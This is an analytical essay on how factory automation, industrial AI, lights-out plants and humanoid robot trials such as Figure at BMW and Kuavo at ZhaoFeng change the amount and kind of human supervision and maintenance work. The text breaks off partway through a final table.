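*Advanced robotics and automation* (Rosen, Heinold and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), cites earlier research which found that AI and advanced robotics have changed tasks more often than they have replaced whole jobs. The report draws on a review of 111 papers and interviews with experts from public bodies, universities and companies. Such experts can compare many workplaces, but they are less likely than an assembler to know that someone has to move a switch by a millimetre.

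The workplace studies contain more of that detail. Sorted by the human roles set out at the beginning, they show changes in different directions.

| Kind of work | Change that researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Production work itself, including inspection | Shrank at all three Michigan firms |
| Setting goals and limits | No clear change |
| Set-up and programming | Grew at Duo and Trio |
| Monitoring | Moved from the floor to the screen in the pulp mills; continued beside the fast robot at Trio |
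| Handling exceptions | Became part of supervisors' work at Trio; remained frequent in the German body shop, mostly as prevention |
| Maintenance and repair | Grew for skilled workers at Uno; assemblers at German suppliers did small repairs themselves |
| Improving the process | Remained with people, as in the valve schedule and the heated mould |
| Answering for the result | Not examined |

The table shows only the direction of change in each role, because the researchers did not measure hours. A few technicians may have replaced many operators, or the new work may have used up most of the labour saved. Duo's lead engineer said that the firm saved indirect as well as direct labour, because the robots recorded quality data that people had previously collected. This would mean that the reduction extended beyond the production floor, but the claim comes from one manager describing a project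 he led.

None of these workplaces had AI in control of production. Uno used machine learning only for inspection. Duo came closest to running without people, with an unattended third shift, but staff still had to program and maintain the robots. The mills Zuboff studied and the machine tools Böhle studied date from the early decades of computer control. Their findings about trust and skill may still apply, but a robot that learned to notice the signs experienced workers rely on would need fewer of the preventive interventions seen in the German body shop.

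Work also moved between employers. Duo avoided using an integrator, an outside company that designs, programs and installs robot systems, because it wanted to change the robot's jobs without calling in a contractor. Its own staff did the programming instead. Suppose this takes 200 hours a year. The factory would record those hours as labour if its own engineer did the programming but not if an integrator did, although the robot needs the same amount of human work either way.

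Some German manufacturers moved work in the opposite direction by hiring outside firms to carry materials within the plant. The assemblers officially had less to do, but they still went looking for parts when a delivery did not arrive. Maintenance contracts can also hide labour. A factory that pays another company to maintain its robots may report few people per robot because the mechanics who visit every week are on the other company's payroll.

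## Comparisons of plants and surveys of firms

If the socio-technical approach is right, the same technology should give different results when work is organised differently. The Durham coal faces fitted this prediction, but two sites always differ in other ways. Researchers who collect the same figures from dozens or thousands of plants can check whether the pattern is general and allow for some of these other differences.

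Companies organise work around the same equipment in different ways. Earlier research cited by Colombari, Geuna and colleagues found that German firms with computer-controlled machine tools more often had one person both program and operate the machine, while American firms usually split the two jobs. To find out whether such choices affect output, researchers need a measure that means the same thing in every plant. Car assembly plants all weld, paint and assemble, which makes them easier to compare than most factories.

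### Sixty-two car plants

MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, compared 62 car assembly plants around the world that made ordinary rather than luxury models. They measured productivity as hours of work per car, adjusted for the car's size and optional equipment. They counted the hours of line workers, maintenance staff and managers, but only for tasks that nearly every plant performs. They measured quality using a survey of new owners in the United States, counting only defects that an assembly plant can cause, such as poor paint or badly fitting panels. If a plant did not sell cars there, they estimated its score from the company's own data.

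The study's main measure of automation was the share of production steps in welding, painting and assembly done by machines, which averaged 24%. It also scored work organisation from 0 to 100 on two sets of practices. Plants scored higher on the first if they kept small stocks and little repair space. They scored higher on the second if they used teamwork, job rotation, training and performance-related pay, and had production workers inspect their own work and suggest improvements.

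A high score meant "lean production" and a low score "mass production". The two sets of practices belong together because a plant without spare stock soon stops when something goes wrong. The plant goes without this stock to make faults visible, so it needs workers who can find the causes.

MacDuffie and Krafcik divided the plants at the average score for automation and for work organisation, and compared the four groups.

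| Work organisation | Less automated plants | More automated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours and 104 defects per 100 cars | 30 hours and 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours and 73 defects | 22 hours and 49 defects |

Among the more automated plants, those using mass production needed 36% more hours per car and had 61% more defects than those using lean production. The socio-technical approach predicts this pattern.

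MacDuffie and Krafcik also concluded that a plant needs lean production to use high levels of automation effectively. The table gives little support for that. Automation was associated with 11 fewer hours per car in mass-production plants and 13 fewer in lean plants, so combining it with lean production was associated with an extra saving of only 2 hours, out of a total gap of 19. There was no extra benefit for defects, which fell by 25 in mass-production plants and 24 in lean ones. The benefit of the combination looks larger in percentage terms because lean plants started from lower figures, but any estimate of it is uncertain because very few lean plants had low levels of automation.

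The researchers also reported that automation and hours per car were more strongly correlated in lean plants (−0.79) than in mass-production plants (−0.56). With 21 plants in one group and 36 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

Their best evidence for the stronger claim comes from six plants that did exceptionally well on both hours and defects. These plants were only slightly more automated than the next-best groups (36% of steps compared with about 30%), but they scored 82 for work organisation, compared with 54 for the next-best group. But all six belonged to Japanese companies, so other things those companies had in common could also explain the result.

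MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, analysed a 1989–90 survey of 62 plants to test whether work practices affect performance as a package rather than one at a time. Measures of the practices in combination predicted productivity and quality better than the separate measures did. This supports the idea behind joint optimisation, but does not independently confirm it, because the data come from the same research programme.

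### Did work organisation make the difference?

Critics argued that practices such as teamwork were simply a sign that a plant was Japanese. MacDuffie and Pil (1995), in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, replied that American and European plants also used teams, and that the survey left out practices peculiar to one country. Their figures on hours per car are stronger evidence against the critics. Japanese plants in Japan averaged 16.8 hours, American-owned plants in North America 24.9 and European-owned plants in Europe 35.3, but the worst plant in Japan took 25.9 hours, more than the American average, so being in Japan did not by itself make a plant productive. MacDuffie and Pil surveyed 88 plants in a second round and again found large differences within each region (*Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, 2002).

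The design of the cars is harder to rule out. Some cars are easier to put together than others, and MacDuffie and Pil acknowledged that they had no good way to correct for this in final assembly. A company that designs cars for easy assembly may also train its workers well. Allowing for the age of each design did not change the basic results, but age is only a rough guide to how easy a car is to build.

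Cause and effect could also run the other way. A profitable plant can afford training and job security, and a well-managed one may be good at both introducing robots and organising teams. MacDuffie and Krafcik had figures from a single period, so they could not tell which came first. They believed, from what they had seen of the industry, that the best companies had established lean production before automating further, but the survey did not test this.

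Following the same plants over time helps because each can be compared with its own past. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* did this for 26 steel plants that all used the same process, which comes close to holding the technology constant. It found that plants that adopted a whole system of practices, including teams, flexible jobs, training and incentive pay, did better. Ichniowski (1995) collected an average of about five years of monthly data on 36 steel production lines and modelled which lines adopted new work practices. Modelling adoption matters because managers choose when to change. If they reorganise a line just as they get a better supervisor or a new order, the whole improvement will look like an effect of the reorganisation in a before-and-after comparison.

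Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean lower costs. Cappelli and Neumark found that such work practices seemed to raise pay but had no apparent effect on a measure of efficiency that included labour costs as well as labour productivity. This is compatible with the car-plant results, because hours per car don't include wages. A plant that cuts its hours by 10% and raises hourly pay by 11% spends about the same on labour as before. The workers are better off, which a socio-technical assessment would count as a gain, but an owner has no financial reason to adopt the arrangement.

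### Involving workers in automation

In a 2023 article in Harvard Business Review, Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that manufacturers often gain productivity from robots but lose flexibility, because only specialists can change what the robots do. They called this "zero-sum automation" and recommended "positive-sum automation", in which companies choose machines that front-line workers can understand and adjust. Armstrong and his MIT colleague Suzanne Berger had earlier visited small and medium-sized American manufacturers and found few robots in them.

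This argument draws on visits and interviews, which can explain how a company gets stuck with an inflexible production line but not how often that happens. Duo, the Detroit parts maker that taught its own staff to program robots, fits the recommendation, but it was chosen as an example of success. Armstrong, Shah and colleagues also surveyed thousands of workers in several countries. Those who solved complex problems at work, or who felt valued by their employer, were more likely to expect new technology to benefit them. The survey measured workers' attitudes, so it does not show that involving workers raises a factory's output.

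### Artificial intelligence in American factories

Much larger data sets exist for AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, uses a mandatory US Census Bureau survey that covered about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The survey questions concerned AI in six functions, including quality control and equipment maintenance, and specific technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. The paper also follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms, comparing 2012 with 2017 and then measuring their growth up to 2021. All of these data predate the spread of generative AI.

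Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little. Cost had prevented or delayed its use according to 43% of managers, and 28% said they had no application for it. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), McElheran and her co-authors report that larger plants and those with more structured management of production were more likely to use AI. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore partly reflect differences in size and management.

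The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and compared plants in standard deviations, a measure of how much plants vary. In the raw data, plants that used more AI produced more value. This advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for size, industry and a few related factors. When they also allowed for management practices, other software, workers' education and the value of equipment, plants that used one standard deviation more AI were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants.

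#### Separating AI from the kind of firm that adopts it

Such adjustments account only for measured differences. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much AI a plant uses but has no other connection with its productivity. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. They reasoned that a plant may happen to have or lack such expertise without being better or worse at making things.

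Plants that did not report this obstacle used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and added about 6% less value than similar plants that did. If AI use was the only reason for the lower value, the effect of a full standard deviation must have been about twelve times as large, because the difference in AI use was only a twelfth of a standard deviation. This calculation gives a loss of 54% per standard deviation, or 44% after also allowing for equipment.

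The 44% loss applies to plants whose use of AI depended on having expertise. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were less likely than average to have digitised their records, so a typical factory should not expect the same loss. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 65%. It is also invalid if managers' answers reflect anything else that affects productivity. For example, a manager may need to be fairly capable to recognise that the plant lacks AI expertise. Plants that did not report this lack would then be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

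McElheran and colleagues tested whether expertise affected productivity in some way other than through AI use. They looked at workshops making small custom orders and at firms with only one plant, two groups in which reported expertise made no difference to AI use. Any such effect should have appeared there too. They found no significant difference in productivity, which is reassuring, but the results are too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the full sample.

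The third method compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. The researchers assumed that hardly any firm used AI in 2012. For each standard deviation of additional AI adoption by 2017, a firm's productivity had fallen by about 2% relative to other firms. This is a better guide to the typical effect than the 44%, although it cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

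Reverse causation remains a concern because struggling plants may turn to AI as a remedy, which could make AI appear to cause a loss. McElheran and colleagues found weak evidence that plants that were less productive in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021. They took this as reassuring because economists usually worry about the opposite case, in which successful firms adopt new technology and make it look better than it is. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed to provide "causal evidence". The December draft says its instrumental-variable analysis does not aim at definitive causal estimates, but still concludes that AI adoption causes losses.

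#### Growth after the initial loss

The researchers call the pattern a "J-curve", in which performance first falls and later rises above its starting point. Firms that used one standard deviation more AI in 2017 grew faster than others from 2017 to 2021, by 0.8 percentage points in employment, 0.5 in revenue and 0.3 in revenue per worker.

This is evidence of faster growth, but not yet of a full recovery. A gain of 0.3% in revenue per worker offsets less than a fifth of a 2% loss, though the two figures measure productivity slightly differently. The data also include only firms that survived until 2021. If some early adopters closed because AI had disrupted their production, leaving them out makes the later results look better. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say when the gains begin to outweigh the losses.

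#### Why older plants lost most

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. In these plants, the estimated loss using the instrumental-variable method was about two-thirds of productivity per standard deviation of AI use, while younger plants showed no significant loss. The data on firms similarly imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones.

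Older plants that adopted AI gave up some management practices. Their non-managerial workers became less likely to review performance figures and to know the production targets. These practices had let people on the floor notice problems and tell others about them, as workers in the German assembly plants did with hidden switches and cracked valves. The researchers estimate that losing these practices explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss, using the effect of good management found in an experiment in Indian factories. The share is closer to a third on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, where successive losses add up.

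The same broad kind of technology was associated with large losses in some plants and none in others, and the plants that lost most also dismantled practices that relied on workers' knowledge. This is the closest these data come to testing the socio-technical claim. The plants weren't all using the same system, though, since "AI" here could mean anything from a sales forecast to a welding robot. Older plants may also have older equipment that is harder to connect to new software.

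Other changes suggest that production itself had to adjust. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, according to the instrumental-variable estimates. Adoption in one plant was also associated with higher productivity at the firm's other plants, so a company that judged AI only by its effect on the adopting plant might underestimate its value. MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and requires systemic change. Believers in full automation could accept this and still consider the disruption temporary, because newer plants would have fewer old practices to disrupt.

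### Maintenance and supervision hours

None of these surveys measures how much human supervision an automated plant needs. The census asked where plants used AI, which technologies they used and what obstacles they faced in adopting it. A plant in which a camera inspects every part counts as an AI user whether one worker glances at the rejects once a day or three workers check every decision. These workers are included in total employment, but the data do not show how they spend their time.

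Official statistics count maintenance workers as a separate occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected that employment of industrial machinery mechanics and related maintenance workers will grow much faster than total employment. The number of mechanics, or their share of the workforce, can rise while maintenance labour per product falls, so this projection does not show that automation replaces one kind of labour with another.

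A hypothetical factory shows how.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Products per year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| All workers | 1,000 | 400 |
| Maintenance workers | 50 | 80 |
| Maintenance share of the workforce | 5% | 20% |
| Maintenance workers per 100,000 products | 50 | 40 |
| All workers per 100,000 products | 1,000 | 200 |

The factory employs 60% more maintenance workers, and their share of the workforce has quadrupled, but each product needs a fifth less maintenance labour. If output had stayed at 100,000 and the factory still needed 80 maintenance workers, maintenance labour per product would have risen by 60%. Readers therefore cannot tell from employment figures alone whether maintenance labour per product rose or fell.

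Robot density, the usual measure of how automated a country's factories are, has a similar problem. It is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, so it rises when factories dismiss workers, even if they install no new robots. If the hypothetical factory had 100 robots throughout, its density would rise from 1,000 to 2,500 because it employed fewer people. Maintenance workers' share of employment rises for the same reason. A country with many robots per employee and a large share of mechanics may therefore have few other workers in its factories.

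Krzywdzinski (2020) compared changes in occupations in the United States, Germany and Japan, and questioned the common view that automation threatens employment, especially in production. Comparisons of countries must also account for differences in what they make and which jobs they count as maintenance. Outsourcing maintenance can move mechanics out of manufacturing employment.

The car-plant studies offer better evidence because they measured labour hours per car. MacDuffie and Pil noted that automation reduces direct labour, but that its effect on indirect labour, which includes maintenance, was less clear, and that some researchers thought indirect labour increased. Their hours per car included both kinds, and more automated plants needed fewer hours in total. Maintenance by the plants' own staff could still have increased, but by less than other labour fell. For example, if a plant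 went from 41 hours per car to 30 while its maintenance rose from 2 hours to 4, its other work must have fallen by 13 hours. Settling the question would take separate figures for maintenance hours per car, including contractors' hours, from plants with different amounts of automation.

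## Records from lights-out factories and humanoid robots

A lights-out factory tests the need for supervision more directly than a survey can. If machines make good parts all night in an empty building, they did not need anyone to watch them, but that does not show how much work people do before and afterwards. Owners publish little about that work. Most available figures come from the companies or from journalists who repeat them, so it matters who produced each figure and what it measures.

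### FANUC's unmanned machining

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, uses its own products in its factories. Its company profile dates its first unmanned machining at night to 1980 (FANUC, 2024). In 2002 it began using robot cells, groups of machine tools with robots that load and unload them, which could run for 720 hours (30 days) without people. FANUC made this claim only for the cells, but popular accounts, including one in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, describe a whole factory that can run empty for a month. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, a list of its current plants, claims unmanned machining for "long hours, including nights and weekends".

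Running unattended for a month is a demanding standard. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an unattended night, that faults come at random and any fault stops the whole cell. A cell that averages 100 hours between stops would run for only 14% of the month's 720 hours on average. To run for 96% of them, it would have to average about 9,000 hours between stops, just over a year. FANUC has not published how often its cells complete a month, or how long they run when they don't.

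Cells get closer to this standard if they can clear small faults themselves. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how this works at a plant that opened in 2018. The plant has 13 groups, each with four to six machine tools and an equal number of robots. When a camera fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step and keeps going, whereas under jidoka a machine would stop and wait for a person. FANUC says it has automated everything there "from input to output", but lists visual inspection and screw inspection as still difficult to automate.

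FANUC improved its sheet-metal plant, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, over two decades. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the plant was the company's first attempt at full automation when it opened in 2000, and short stops were one of its early problems. A second building in 2011 had better-placed buffers and robots with built-in cameras. A third, in 2016, had automatic checks on bends and welds. When FANUC renewed the first building in 2022, it switched to wireless devices to avoid trouble with cables and installed equipment that cleans the dies. Each change removed a cause of stops or a maintenance task, but FANUC still aimed to run the renewed building for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than with no staff.

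Automation has also reduced set-up work. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a motor-parts plant, consolidated under one roof in June 2024, where machines change the jaws that grip parts in the lathe and top up the cutting fluid. FANUC also improved the ventilation there to make the air safe for people, who presumably still spend time on the floor.

FANUC Europe's chief executive, Shinichi Tanzawa, said in a 2021 interview with Controls, Drives & Automation, *Leading by example*, that only a handful of people worked at some of the company's plants. He said most of its factory staff were engineers behind the scenes, who got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, wrote in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* that one FANUC plant where robots build robots had four workers per shift, but gave no source for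 the number. Both figures describe FANUC's most automated plants. In others, people assemble machine spindles alongside collaborative robots, or work with them to put together heavy units.

### Shavers at Philips in Drachten

*Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes a Philips shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms worked three shifts a day, 365 days a year. It was never a dark factory, because several dozen people worked on each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in Zhuhai, China. The robots moved so fast that Philips had put them behind glass to protect the staff who supervised them.

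Tilley gives a much smaller number of workers, writing that robots at the Dutch plant outnumbered "the nine production workers" by more than 14 to 1, which fits Markoff's count of 128 robots. Nine people cannot be the whole staff if several dozen worked each shift. The nine may be the operators of one line, without the technicians and packers, but Tilley did not define them. Markoff visited the factory, so his figure is the better guide to how many people were in the building. La Gaceta reports that the nine workers handle final quality checks, repairs, recalibration and the reprogramming of the line for new shavers, which is plausible, but it cites no source.

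Later figures don't establish the ratio of robots to workers. *The robots feature both precision and speed* (2017), a press release from the supplier Omron, reports 200 robots. DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024) reports that Philips employed 1,700 people in Drachten, but that figure includes workers on other products, such as toothbrushes, and the site also has a research and development centre.

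Philips had robots that could assemble shavers, yet it employed hundreds of people at the sister plant in Zhuhai, China, to do the same work by hand. Cost probably explains why people still did this work, since robots were able to do it, although the two plants may have made different models. In 2024 the company planned to move the production of baby bottles and some other household products from Drachten to Indonesia and an outside supplier, and to cut 400 jobs. It kept shavers and toothbrushes in the Netherlands.

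### Xiaomi's phone factory

In early 2024 the phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant in Changping, a district of Beijing, that can make about 10 million phones a year. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) says robots do most of the work, but BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* claims that the plant operates with no human workers on site. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* also describes production lines without people, and repeats the company's claim that the system can diagnose and fix its own problems.

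SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* is more cautious, saying that 81% of the production line is automated and that people still handle supervision and maintenance. It also corrects the claim that the factory makes a phone every second, since 10 million phones a year is one every 3.15 seconds. Xiaomi could have automated every process it considers "key" and still have left about a fifth of the line to people. It is unclear whether the 81% refers to steps, machines or working time.

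Notebookcheck, a technology site, visited Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, presumably the same one, and reported 220 employees for a 310-metre line that makes 600 phones an hour. It said a conventional line needs about 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour. If both numbers count people at work at the same time, each phone takes 22 minutes of labour, compared with 90 on a conventional line.

Saving three-quarters of the labour is a large achievement, but a line that still needs 220 people is far from an empty factory. At 600 phones an hour, making 10 million phones a year would take about two lines running nonstop, and therefore at least 440 people. The comparison with a conventional line probably comes from Xiaomi, which Notebookcheck lists as one of its sources.

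### Chinese plants reported in 2026

A Shenyang Machine Tool plant comes closer to the popular picture of a lights-out factory. A reporter who visited at ten in the evening saw hardly anyone. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped them in place. According to People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a Japanese-language report based on the state news agency Xinhua, the plant can run 24 hours a day, and the company has converted three workshops in this way.

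A section head there recalled that one person used to manage one or two machines at most and loaded them by hand. He said production efficiency had since risen by 50%, but the report does not include how many machines each person manages today. One of the plant's AI systems raises an alarm when it detects fire or somebody smoking in important areas, which suggests that people still enter the building.

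The same report covers an ore-processing plant of the Ansteel group's Guanbaoshan mining company. Robots inspect and clean around two large ball mills, which grind the ore, and staff can control the whole process from a centre 2 kilometres away. The plant has taken people off the floor, but they may still supervise the process. If someone sits at the controls throughout the shift, the job is much like the one Bainbridge described in process plants.

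### Stable products and controlled parts

These plants have very different claims to the name "lights-out".

| Plant | Work reported without people on the floor | People reported | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC machining plants | Robot cells on nights and weekends, with a claimed capability of 720 hours | A handful at some plants | Mostly behind the scenes, with alarms on their phones |
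| Philips, Drachten | None | Several dozen per shift in 2012 | On the factory floor |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Disputed | 220 per line | Not specified |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Machining of large parts at night, with hardly anyone in sight | No figure | Not specified |
| Guanbaoshan | Milling of ore | No figure | Control centre 2 km away |

FANUC's cells are the strongest evidence against the view that complex production needs continuous supervision. They cut metal to close tolerances, with many moving parts and tools that wear, and the company has run them through the night for more than 40 years. The cells still need engineers to answer alarms, prepare the machines and inspect what the cameras cannot judge, but none of this work requires a person to stand beside a machine while it runs.

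The cells can run unattended because engineers have removed most of the variety before the shift starts. The convincing cases in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) have large volumes and few variants, such as a cell that makes one part for weeks. Robots load the cell, gauges measure the parts during cutting, and sensors track tool wear. In Ashby's terms, engineers reduce the number of disturbances until the machine has a response for nearly all of them. A new product mix, or a single fixture that drifts out of position, can bring back disturbances that the cell cannot handle.

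Philips gave up flexibility to make assembly reliable. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a project description from a European association for manufacturing research, explains that the robots in Drachten could in principle do varied work, but that everything Philips did to stabilise the process restricted them. The order of the steps cannot change and the parts can differ only slightly in shape, so each line makes one to three very similar variants. In 2012 the engineer in charge of the assembly line had told Markoff, "With these machines, we can make any consumer device in the world." The robots may have been that versatile, but stabilising the process limited what each line could make.

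Even factories that need few people for routine production need more of them when the product changes. Notebookcheck reported that Xiaomi's lines can switch to a new model in ten hours instead of a week. If so, they reduce the changeover work, although the number of people who do it is unknown. Running unattended is harder for small workshops, because a cell also needs extra sensors, automatic inspection and equipment to clear away metal chips. Singh argues that firms with steady demand recover the cost of this equipment but those with short runs rarely do, so cost will keep people beside some machines that could technically run alone.

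Maintenance also limits how long a plant can run unattended. FANUC sells software to predict failures and designs its products to be reliable, to give warning before they break and to be easy to repair, all of which should raise their availability. Singh reports that many factories have only installed sensors that feed a dashboard. If the software cannot order a tool change itself, someone has to be on duty to read the warning.

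### Figure's robots at BMW

Lights-out factories are laid out to suit their machines, whereas makers of humanoid robots want them to work among the shelves, aisles and fixtures that people already use. A humanoid robot should therefore meet more variety than a fixed arm in a work cell, so records of its work could show how well machines now handle exceptions.

The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robot maker Figure used its Figure 02 model to load sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. A person normally does this job, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the deployment lasted 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday once the robot was on the active line. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded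 more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots were used.

Figure set three targets for the robot: complete each cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift; and need no interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure shared no data on how well the robots met these targets. Figure did write that "every intervention logged" had shaped its next design, so it presumably has a count of interventions.

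A ten-hour shift holds about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a 1% failure rate means about four failed cycles per shift. The accuracy target and the intervention goal are therefore compatible only if the robot can correct its own mistakes or the line can keep running despite them. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds in exactly 99% of cycles completes a full shift without a failure about once in 74 shifts. To do so in half of all shifts, it would have to succeed in about 99.84% of cycles.

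The published totals imply a slower pace than the target. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that is 150 seconds per cycle, 66 seconds more than the target. Figure's account does not explain the gap. The robot may have waited for the welding machine or the next car. The hours may also include stops and resets, or the time of two robots that took turns. These explanations have different implications for human work, because stops and resets might require a person's help, while waiting for a car does not.

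Figure reported "minimal hardware failures" without saying how many, and it named the forearm as the part that failed most. For the next model, Figure 03, its engineers removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, which is the kind of progress that advocates of full automation expect. But without the number of failures and the time each repair took, outsiders cannot calculate the robot's availability or check whether the new wrist improved it.

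### Kuavo at ZhaoFeng

The Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng uses Kuavo robots, made by Leju Robotics, to load and unload parts for wheel hubs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98% after a year in operation, whereas Figure published a target.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Kuavo at ZhaoFeng |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 | 15, at 15 workstations |
| Running time | More than 1,250 hours | About 1,000 hours |
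| Parts | More than 90,000 | More than 60,000 |
| Success rate | Above 99% of three-part cycles (target) | Above 98% |
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds for three parts (target) | 35–40 seconds |
| A skilled worker's time | No figure | About 15 seconds |
| Failed cycles in ten hours without a break, at 99% and 98% | About 4 per robot | 18–21 per robot |
| Interventions | No figure | No figure |

Figure's 99% target allows one failure in 100 cycles of three parts, or roughly one in 300 parts, while ZhaoFeng's 98% rate allows up to one in 50. The gap is therefore larger than the percentages suggest, but comparing a target with a result does not show that Figure's robot is better.

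If all 15 Kuavo robots worked without a break and failed on 2% of attempts, the workshop would have a failed attempt about every two minutes. After some failures, the robot could grasp the part again without help, but others might leave a bearing on the floor. The number of staff the workshop needs depends on how many failures require help, which City News Service does not report.

The running time is also ambiguous. If 1,000 hours is the total for the whole group, each robot ran for about 67 hours in a year and made one part per minute, on average. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it made only one part every 15 minutes on average. The first reading is more likely, and would make this a long trial at low intensity. The company says the robots' mean time between failures meets its standard, but again gives no number.

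The robots' hands could not hold the parts steadily at first, and reaching 98% success took about 15,000 rounds of grasp training while engineers adjusted grip force and software. Success above 95% is feasible in a laboratory, but oil stains, changing light and people walking past made it harder to achieve in the workshop. That effort counts as human work on set-up, and it could benefit many more robots if they start with the same skill. The robots already handle more than ten types of part, although all the parts have an inner diameter between 80 and 120 millimetres.

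ZhaoFeng next aims to match a worker's loading time of 15 seconds. One worker currently does as much loading as two or three humanoids. A fixed robot arm can take as little as 10 seconds, so the case for the humanoid is that a small factory can move it to another job without rebuilding the line. Because its value depends on handling variety, the missing count of human interventions matters more here than at a FANUC cell.

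### UBTECH and the second BMW deployment

Humanoid robots now also help build other humanoids. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year and one finished robot every ten minutes. MixNews, a Latvian news site citing Xinhua, adds that people and robots work together there and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do.

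At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or some 210 eight-hour shifts. UBTECH could reach its planned output with a single day shift, so the plan is not evidence that it produces robots at night. UBTECH says its Walker S2 model can change its own battery in about three minutes while a second battery keeps it running. This removes one small task for people, but they still have to maintain and repair the robot.

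At Spartanburg, BMW has moved on to Figure 03 and given it a less orderly job. The robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and places them in a cart in the order the assembly line needs them. All About Industries lists new features such as wireless charging, touch sensors and cameras in the palms, but no results. In August 2026, The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) still described the humanoids at the plant as undergoing field tests, and reported experts' doubts that such robots would bring the promised gains in efficiency. Sorting mixed parts should test how well a robot handles variety better than loading the same three pieces of metal all day, so a count of human interventions in this job would be more informative than one from the first.

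### The forecast of a dark car factory by 2030

The research firms Gartner and Warburg Research expect the world's first lights-out car factory by 2030 at the latest, according to Vezess, a Hungarian motoring site citing Automotive News Europe. Vezess also reports that 12 of the world's 25 largest carmakers are running advanced trials of robotic production, and that the first such factory is most likely to be in the United States or China.

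The forecast depends on carmakers automating two remaining steps: installing the wiring harness, which is the car's bundle of electric cables, and fitting out the interior. To do this, they would have to redesign both the cars and the way they plan production. Carmakers have automated every other step, but not necessarily in the same plant. One plant may have automated painting and another the mounting of doors, while a dark factory needs all the steps to work in one building, reliably enough that their stoppages do not add up.

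City News Service is less optimistic about one of the missing steps, and does not expect humanoid robots to assemble wiring harnesses for at least eight years. This estimate and the 2030 forecast could both be right, because a carmaker might simplify a car's wiring instead of waiting for a robot that can handle the present kind. The 2030 forecast also concerns robots on the assembly line, and Vezess expects some of the displaced workers to maintain them, so the factory would still need people even if the forecast came true.

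### What a usable record would contain

A company that wanted to show how much help its robots need would have to publish four things besides hours and parts.

The first is the number of times people intervened and the total running time that number covers. The count should include remote help and the small preventive adjustments that never stop a machine, like those in the German body shop. For a lights-out plant, the length of every unattended run would be more informative than the length of the longest one, since a cell that once ran for 720 hours may usually stop after 50.

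The records also need to state the cause of each intervention. Listing dropped parts, late deliveries, worn tools and software faults separately would show whether engineers are removing old causes faster than new ones appear. If the company marks every change of product on the same list, readers can also test the earlier prediction about new products and jumps in human work.

Records should list repair hours separately from the number of events, because a reset on the line and a day's work on a robot's forearm each count as one event. They should include both the time people spent working and the time the machine was stopped.

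A factory's figures can also omit the hours of the vendor's on-site staff, just as they can omit those of outside mechanics. Markoff described a grocery warehouse in Arizona where senior employees maintained a new storage system from a German supplier until the supplier took over the maintenance with workers it had hired itself. This error is especially likely in trials of new robots, since the maker's engineers may be on site every day.

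A hypothetical trial of 1,000 robot-hours shows how much the choice of items matters.

| Human work | Hours |
|---|---|
| 40 interventions of 3 minutes | 2 |
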